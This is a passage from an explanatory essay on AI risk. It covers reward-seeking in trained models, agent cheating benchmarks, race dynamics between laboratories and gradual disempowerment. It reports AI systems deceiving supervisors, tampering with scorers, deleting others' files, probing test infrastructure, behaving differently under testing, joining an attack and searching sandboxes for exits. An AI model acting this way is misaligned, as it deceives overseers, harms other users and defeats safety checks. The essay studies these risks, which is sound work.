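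Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that wants to do the job properly, since both behave well when the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

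The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one record the researchers picked out, the late version reasoned, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise anyway.

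The researchers found a similar trend in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They compared four versions of o3 on 14 sets of tasks and found that the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training progressed. The relative influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and European Union law changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase reward-seeking, but it does not always do so.

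*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) examines why this might happen. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis.

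Some made-up numbers show how this could work. If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a habit that suits only that task can succeed 1,000 times. The general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed just as often, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each narrow habit can succeed only 10 times, while the general strategy can still succeed 1,000 times. Suppose that each success multiplies the odds of using the same approach again by 1.02. Ten successes multiply them by about 1.2, and a thousand multiply them by about 400 million. The general strategy can then overtake the narrow habits even if the model first used it only once in a million attempts.

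This complicates the lesson of the coin experiment, in which training on more varied levels broke the agent's habit of running to the right. Variety weakens habits that work only in some situations, but it favours anything that works in all of them. Doing what the developers want also works in all of them if the grader always rewards it, but if the grader makes mistakes, aiming for the grader's approval earns slightly more reward.

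Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would all earn high scores in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A reward-seeker would have no reason to harm anyone while good behaviour earned the best score, but Højmark and colleagues point out that it might eventually try to seize control of the scoring.

### Cheating from 0.8% to 62.8%

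In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

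OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap this wide is evidence against the idea that cheating is an unavoidable result of training capable agents. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods affect how often its models cheat. Google's own models also vary, and two of its newer ones, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot simply train their models on them.

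There is more direct evidence that developers can shape such traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved their results on dozens of other tests. The improvement also persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave. The kind of training that can teach a model to please its grader can therefore also teach it to behave well, at least as measured by tests.

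The low figures do not show why a model does not cheat. It might have learned to do the job properly, or it might have learned that testers catch cheats. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Far more capable systems would be better at recognising tests, which makes this problem more serious for them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from AISI that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. Cheating on a task is also very different from seeking power over people. A low rate of cheating gives some reassurance about power-seeking, but nobody has shown how much.

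### How the random and directed arguments differ

Chance failures and the pursuit of a goal should leave different traces.

| | If chance settles the outcome | If the AI's goals direct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Early warnings** | Small failures come first and are much more common than large ones | Warnings come while the AI is weak or careless, and may stop once it can recognise tests |
| **Differences between models** | Partly luck, so repeating the same training can give a different result | Mostly training, so models with similar training behave alike |
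| **Repeated attempts** | Each attempt is about as likely to fail as the last | The AI learns from each attempt and tries another way |
| **Whether failures coincide** | Only if they have a shared cause | Often, because copies share a goal and can help each other |

The row on early warnings raises a problem for people who believe the directed argument. If they treat cheating as evidence of dangerous goals, and an absence of cheating as evidence that the AI is hiding them, then nothing could count against their view. They need a test whose result could. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues, which Olmo 3 passed, is such a test, because a model that behaves the same way whatever it believes about the grader is not behaving well just to please it.

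Agents do fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% of them cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The breach of Hugging Face followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact and that 700 of them joined the attack.

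This shows that it would be a mistake to count each agent as a separate safeguard against the others. A developer that uses one AI agent to watch another may find that both cheat. The evidence does not prove that the agents shared a goal of their own, because faults also spread from one power line to the next without any goal.

### Why adaptation defeats the usual estimates

A safety estimate for random faults reflects the average weakness of the barriers, but an adaptive agent can search for the weakest one. Suppose a sandbox has 100 possible ways out and one of them is open. A random fault that tests one of the 100 gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries them one by one, without repeating itself, is certain to get out within 100 attempts and needs about 50 on average.

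Repairs also protect less against an agent looking for a way out than against random faults. If engineers close nine of ten ways out, they cut the risk from random faults by 90%, but an agent with enough time still finds the last one. The repairs delay the agent, which helps if people are watching and can stop it before it gets out.

Present-day agents already behave a little like this. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.

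An adaptive system can also make the measurements behind an estimate unreliable. If an agent passes all 3,000 tests it is given, and the tests are a fair sample of its later work, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. But if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, engineers learn very little from those passes about what it will do elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

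### Harm that only the AI intends

By Byrnes's test, an AI killing everyone in pursuit of its own goal would be an accident. If an accident is instead harm that nobody intended, the answer depends on whether an AI can intend harm. Boudry would say that it cannot. He compares a model that appears to deceive people to a chatbot that professes undying love, because both the deception and the love are only apparent. The AI Futures Project, whose scenarios he criticises, defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". In that practical sense, the version of o3 that planned to break its promise and then broke it acted intentionally, whether or not it was conscious.

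If a nurse poisons patients, nobody would call the deaths accidents, even though the hospital did not want them and may have had no reason to suspect her. If a faulty pump gives the same patients a fatal dose, the deaths are accidents. A misaligned AI would be like the nurse in that it would try to get around safeguards, such as a lock on the medicine cabinet. It would be like the pump in that it is a product, and the people who built and installed it would be responsible for what it did. "Accident" is a fair word for harm those people did not intend, but engineers who rely on it when they design safeguards will prepare for malfunctions and not for an AI that tries to defeat the safeguards.

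## Competition between developers

A laboratory may understand the dangers of a power-seeking AI and still launch one before it is safe, because it expects a rival to launch first if it waits. This can happen even if no developer is malicious or careless. The risk is structural, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, if one laboratory could do little to reduce it by being more careful.

### Two laboratories

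Suppose two laboratories are working on a powerful AI, and each can race or stop. Winning is worth 100. If at least one of them races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each laboratory loses D, even if it stopped. If both race, each wins half the time. If both stop, each gets 0.

A laboratory that races alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D. If both race, each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × D. A laboratory that stops while its rival races has no chance of winning but still faces the risk, so it can expect −0.1 × D. If its rival races, a laboratory can therefore expect 45 more from racing than from stopping, whatever D is.

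| What happens | Payoff if D = 500 | Payoff if D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory races alone | 40 | −10 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −5 | −55 |
| The laboratory stops and its rival races | −50 | −100 |

If D is 500, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and expect −5, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not solve it, because each laboratory would gain by breaking the promise.

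If D is 1,000, a laboratory no longer gains by racing alone, and each would stop if it were sure that the other would too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a hare. Both laboratories might stop, but if they distrust each other, both might race. Well-meaning developers, who count the harm to everyone else as part of D, are more likely to be in a stag hunt, but they might still race if each suspects that the other will.

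The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when D passes 900, or nine times the value of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives the general rule that if the chance of catastrophe is *q*, the game is a stag hunt once the catastrophe is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as winning is good. With a 1% chance, it has to be more than 99 times as bad, which the post calls plausible because humanity would lose its whole future. A commenter pointed out that the head of a laboratory might see it differently, since winning could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The game therefore depends partly on what the laboratories' leaders privately want.

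Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about countries. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that states rationally put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs imply a race would be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma and think cooperation is achievable.

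### How much safety to give up

Real laboratories can also keep racing and choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

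If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each settles on

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. Suppose there are two teams, and μ and *e* are both 1. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and a win is worth *s* to it. But its AI also becomes one point more dangerous, which matters only in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a one-in-four chance of winning safely. If both had kept to full safety, each would have had a one-in-two chance.

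With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls by half, the chance drops to 60% for five teams and to zero for two, so the risk depends a lot on how much the teams dislike the idea of each other winning.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with *e* = 1 know their own skill or both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it can't win otherwise, and a leading team that knows its rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

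The percentages depend on the numbers chosen, so they are not forecasts. The model shows how a race can reduce safety, but it assumes there is a race and that the teams cannot drop out, make agreements or share their safety research.

### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, which is that even the prospect of a much worse catastrophe would not slow the race. In his model, an AI worth V is safe with probability π and costs I to launch. If the winner takes everything, the two players can expect:

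Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Launching first is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.9, D is 1,000 and I is 9. A laboratory that launches can expect to lose 19, while one that follows can expect to lose 100. It therefore launches, although it would rather that nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10, where launching becomes better than following, to about 121, where the expected payoff from launching becomes positive. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If D doubles to 2,000, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper limit rises to about 232.

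In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. The risk of catastrophe is a reason only against striking, so the threat of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

But Tan compares launching only with letting the rival launch, and leaves out the possibility that neither launches, which would be worth 0 to both. His result therefore matches the one in the two-laboratory example, where racing beats stopping by 45 whatever D is, but only if the rival races. Tan assumes the rival will race because he thinks the race is already under way, so a player can expect its opponent to speed up by default.

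He also compares the two payoffs as if the rival would launch at the same moment and with the same risk. Yet in his own model, more time for safety research makes an AI safer. If one laboratory's restraint delays the launch long enough to cut the risk from 10% to 6%, the delay is worth 40 to that laboratory when D is 1,000 and 400 when D is 10,000. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, and if it is large enough, waiting is better than launching.

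### Certain rivals and equal risks

Few laboratories can be certain what their rivals will do. In the two-laboratory example with D at 1,000, a laboratory should stop if it thinks the chance of its rival stopping is above 82%. If D is 10,000, that threshold falls to about 5%. So a worse catastrophe can deter a laboratory after all, as long as there is some chance that its rival will stop too.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. This makes sense if the first powerful AI could prevent anyone from building another. But if both systems will exist, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk when both race is 19%. Against a rival who races, a laboratory then does slightly better by stopping if D is 500, and much better if D is 1,000. If D is 1,000, it should stop regardless of what its rival does. The argument for racing therefore depends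 heavily on how suddenly one system would come to dominate.

Laboratories may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Suppose each thinks that its own AI would carry a 10% risk and its rival's a 20% risk. If D is 1,000, launching first is worth an extra 100 to each, as much as the prize itself. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium", and he finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Because the premium grows with D, the people who worry most about catastrophe may race the hardest. But two laboratories cannot each be safer than the other, so at least one is mistaken.

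### Talks and penalties

Talking to each other does little for competitors in a true prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it may be enough to get them to cooperate if each can check what the other is doing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied a game in which two countries can each develop AI carefully or quickly. They found that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from rushing exceeds the shared harm from a risky AI, and otherwise a coordination game like the stag hunt.

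They then let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds the AI. Suppose the one-off gain from rushing exceeds the shared cost by 20. If the AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any round, a country whose rival is careful will stay careful too, provided that this earns it at least about 1 more per round than if both rushed. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 20 more. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when the AI seems far off than when it seems close. Tan likewise expects that monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could trigger a last-minute rush when a country that is behind learns that its rival is about to win.

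A regulator could change the payoffs in the table more directly by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 45 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. It would have to apply to both laboratories, which is difficult if they are in different countries.

Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding growing risks of catastrophe to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

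### "There is no pause button"

Some people think that no agreement to stop could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because being a few months behind could mean losing permanently. The writer Hunter Ash argued that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, cannot be built without being used, so a country that stopped would be unable to retaliate if its rival continued in secret. Ash concluded that the race cannot be paused and that the winner will take everything.

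The danger of a secret project is real. It is the worst payoff in the table, which is why a laboratory may need to be 82% sure of its rival. But Ash also claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replied, a 50% threshold makes sense only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues partly from history that AI development is not inevitable. The United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have made little use of human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement between them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until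 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think.

These examples show that people can leave a valuable technology alone for decades. They are less helpful for judging a race, because nobody expected a strep vaccine to give one country dominance over others. Weapons are a closer comparison. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is less encouraging. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

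Environmental treaties have a mixed record too. Aschenbrenner cites climate treaties as a failure at what he considers a much easier problem, and global emissions have kept rising. But every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals. AI laboratories have no similar substitute for winning the race to build the most advanced AI. However, far fewer companies can build such AI than can emit carbon dioxide, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate and check.

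Grace also doubts that speed is always the best selfish strategy. In her simple model, a developer divides its effort between speed and safety while its rival puts everything into speed. In one case, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival might also misuse a safe one. If the developer works only on safety, it cannot win, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. Working only on safety is still its best strategy in this case. Grace admits that her models are probably not very good, and the best strategy changes with the numbers. Still, the models suggest that being in a race does not by itself make speed the best strategy.

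### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI, one of the leading competitors, paused some of its model development in 2026. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach of Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. It had tightened security at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

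Anthropic did not follow. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

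So a company can pause without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI meant both halts to be temporary, and it did not leave the race. A short pause can make sense even for a selfish competitor. Suppose that both laboratories in the example are racing, D is 1,000, and a pause lowers one laboratory's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. That laboratory loses 4.5 points, but the pause is still worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Staying out for a year would be much harder to justify on the same grounds.

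The pauses also partly contradict Tan, who predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. OpenAI slowed down after such a warning. Tan could answer that the breach changed OpenAI's payoffs by bringing pressure from lawmakers and reputational damage that its rivals did not fully share. In his model, harm that falls only on the company that launches still counts against launching.

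It is harder to tell whether the companies would stop together. According to Condon, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, as laboratories in a stag hunt would do. But they risk little by calling for one when the government refuses to impose it. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about the dangers of AI, and then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

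### Explanation or excuse

People often cite the AI race to justify risks to others. Grace (2026) replies in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that being in a race isn't enough, because going fast must also be in the racers' interest. If someone has to endanger your family to win a chess championship, it matters whether there is a championship. The title refers to cities that hurry to pull in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

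If the laboratories are in a stag hunt, they race because they don't trust each other. A laboratory that never tried to build trust, or told everyone that agreement was impossible, can't claim it had no choice.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs explain only why racing is in each laboratory's interest. Tan's standard for what would be best for society counts the catastrophe's harm to each of the two players but leaves out the harm to everyone else. Grace (2022) denies that AI researchers have any moral right to endanger those people.

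In the two-laboratory example, the risk is 10% whether one laboratory races or both do, so each can truthfully say that its decision added no risk because its rival would have raced anyway. Together, however, they have raised the risk from zero to 10%. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person's shot changed whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

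Competition can reduce blame. A laboratory that openly offers to stop if others do, and helps make such an agreement possible, is less to blame than one that works to prevent it. But pressure rarely removes all responsibility. Under the Model Penal Code, a person can plead duress only if someone used or threatened unlawful force, so fear of losing to a competitor would not count. The Code also denies this defence to anyone who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to face such pressure, and the founders of AI laboratories chose to compete.

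## Gradual replacement that nobody decides on

Even if AI laboratories stopped racing each other and built only AI that followed instructions, the companies, armies and governments that use it would still compete with their rivals. Each may do better by handing a little more work to machines than its rivals do. Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future, or die out, through millions of ordinary decisions like these.

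### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a four-step story about how this could happen. In the first step, AI spreads because it helps the people who use it. Companies buy software to advise their managers and find that it can do most of the managers' work. Other software replaces engineers and then improves the management software. Goods become cheaper, many people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country.

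In the second step, competition gradually moves control from people to machines. Automated companies make deals faster, so they prefer to trade with each other. Companies that keep human workers cannot match the automated companies' prices, so they fail.

The third step is a failure to agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that a person could easily follow. Even the boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it.

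Finally, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need. They no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect them, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By this time people depend on the companies for their basic needs, so shutting the companies down would cause decades of hardship at best. At worst, humanity would die out before it could organise a defence.

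Critch and Russell cite the flash crash of 2010 as a real precedent. It supports the part of the story in which programs working for different owners together cause harm that none of the owners chose. It is weaker evidence for the third step, because the crash took minutes, hardly anyone wanted it to continue, and the exchanges had the authority to stop trading. In the story, the harm builds up over years alongside cheap goods, and many people would oppose a halt.

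Critch had published earlier versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member.

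Critch varied the story to make the same point about competition. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end in extinction. If he is right, closing one reckless company would mostly change which company led.

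These stories illustrate the idea but don't prove it, since an author can give any number of stories the same ending. They also leave it unclear why a company's AI would let its owners starve if it obeys them. Part of the answer may be that the owners give up control for the sake of speed. An AI chief executive that consults its board before every deal will lose deals, so each board tells its AI to consult less, while wishing that other boards wouldn't do the same. This explains how owners could lose touch with their companies, but not why an obedient AI would ignore them when food ran short. For that to happen, the AI must be at least somewhat misaligned, or the owners must have lost the ability to give it orders.

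### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that people underestimate the extent to which institutions serve them only because institutions need them. People steer the economy and the state deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the economy also serves people because companies need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages on things like coffee, so other companies grow and sell it. When the paper came out in 2025, wages and other payments for labour had made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century.

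Similarly, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies need living followers to spread them, which limits how much harm they can do. If AI did all this work, institutions would lose these reasons to serve people. People would also have less deliberate control over institutions, because strikes have little effect when the strikers' work isn't needed.

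Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less need to respond to their citizens. The comparison is useful but does not show that the loss is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the state depends less on its people.

Protecting people in one part of society may leave them weaker in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

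The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, only the second of which leads directly towards extinction. In relative disempowerment, people make a shrinking share of the decisions, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route, which she calls "accumulative" risk. Smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor. In her scenario for 2040, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices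 to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Together these problems make society fragile, even though each might be manageable alone.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, whereas those in *Gradual Disempowerment* may run better than ever while ceasing to serve people. Her scenario is closer to Perrow's accidents, since the shock that triggers the collapse may be a matter of chance. A collapse that cut off the electricity would also stop much of the AI. Gradual disempowerment moves more consistently in one direction, because the incentive to replace people remains after each step.

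### How selection gives chance a direction

In 2023 Hendrycks argued that natural selection would create similar pressure. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them leave more descendants. AI systems meet all three. They differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and users copy some far more than others. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company can easily drop an AI that is simple to switch off, but may keep one that its daily work depends on.

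Selection can produce a predictable result from random differences. Genetic mutations happen regardless of what an animal needs, but those that help it reproduce become more common.

The same is true of companies. Suppose that AI-run firms grow by 10% in an average year and human-run firms by 5%, but that luck typically moves a firm's growth up or down by 20 percentage points. An AI-run firm then outgrows a given human-run firm in only about 57% of years. But if there are 10,000 firms of each kind and each firm's luck is independent, the AI-run firms as a group grow faster practically every year.

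At these growth rates, AI-run firms that start with 1% of the economy would have about 9% after 50 years and 51% after 100, even though nobody chose that outcome. The table also shows results under other assumptions.

| Yearly growth | AI-run share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 150 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-run 10%, human-run 5% | 9% | 51% | 92% |
| AI-run 7.5%, human-run 5% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
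| Both 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI-run 10%, human-run 5%, and 2% of human-run business switches to AI each year | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The change stops if the growth advantage is removed, but only slows if it is halved. After a century at the original rates, human-run firms would be about 130 times their original size. This disempowerment is relative, and the people running those firms might see it as success.

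Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses as a starting point for a model of AI evolution. It splits the change in the average of a trait into two parts. One comes from selection, and the other from differences between parents and offspring. If *p* is the AI-run share, selection changes it each year by

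*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *h*)/*m*.

Here *a* (1.10) and *h* (1.05) are the factors by which AI-run and human-run firms grow each year, and *m* is the average factor for the whole economy. The share rises by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year, so the change is hardest to notice at the start, when it would be easiest to stop. When the share reaches one half, it is rising by about 1.2 points a year.

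The second part of the equation includes firms that switch from human to AI management. In the table's last row, these firms shorten the time to the halfway point from about 99 years to 22. Removing the growth advantage would not stop firms from switching unless it also removed their reason to switch.

### Wild animals and domestic ones

Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness is more doubtful than his claim that selection applies to AI. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection also produced spaniels. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as wolves, but people decide which dogs breed, and they have often chosen the obedient ones and killed the aggressive ones. People have likewise decided, so far, which AI systems to build, copy and abandon. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks applies lessons from blind selection to a process that people guide. A domesticated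 AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, but it would have the traits its breeders wanted.

They also deny that market competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate the industry. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But farmers bred useful crops long before anyone understood genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

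*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes their side and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive, even to the point of flattering its users' delusions. The outcome depends on what people select for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that training systems to beat one another could favour aggression and deception, as competition may have done in humans. Both predictions could be right if companies want submissive AI to serve customers and aggressive AI to negotiate with rivals.

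The comparison with dogs works best when one breeder oversees the whole breed. Charles Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. A market for AI may be more like this, because each customer deliberately chooses a system without anyone deciding what all the systems together will become.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, so variation is no longer random, and humans decide how much computing power each system gets. He proves that if deceiving the human judges helps a system succeed, selection will favour deception as well as ability. He suggests judging the systems by objective tests instead. This would help only if the tests measured everything that mattered, and it is difficult to test whether a system will harm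 people in the long run.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model when selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping uses up resources. Copies of an AI model share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. If people mainly repair the models that have helped them, helpful models are more likely to survive such faults. This requires that people judge accurately which models have helped and that the models need human repairs. If AI can repair itself well enough, selection stops favouring helpfulness even when people judge perfectly.

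The first condition may fail too. Judging AI takes effort, while everyone benefits from the better AI that results, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favour some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive. But if AI cannot recover from faults without people, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives humanity to extinction. The model is highly simplified, but its results make AI's ability to maintain and copy itself without human help an important warning sign. For the same reason, Boudry worries about AI systems that copy themselves in the wild.

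Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks does not rule out the production web, however, because the companies in that scenario need not use selfish AI. Even if every AI system were docile, customers who always bought from the cheapest supplier would still select for companies without people.

### Would anyone step in?

The simplest remedy is for consumers to buy from companies that people still run. Their record on aircraft safety is encouraging, but a crash is easy to notice and passengers have a personal reason to avoid the next one. Someone who pays extra for human-made goods bears the whole cost and has almost no effect on who controls the economy. There may also be no obvious moment to object. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI alone. If wages then fall, consumers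 will have less money to influence companies with.

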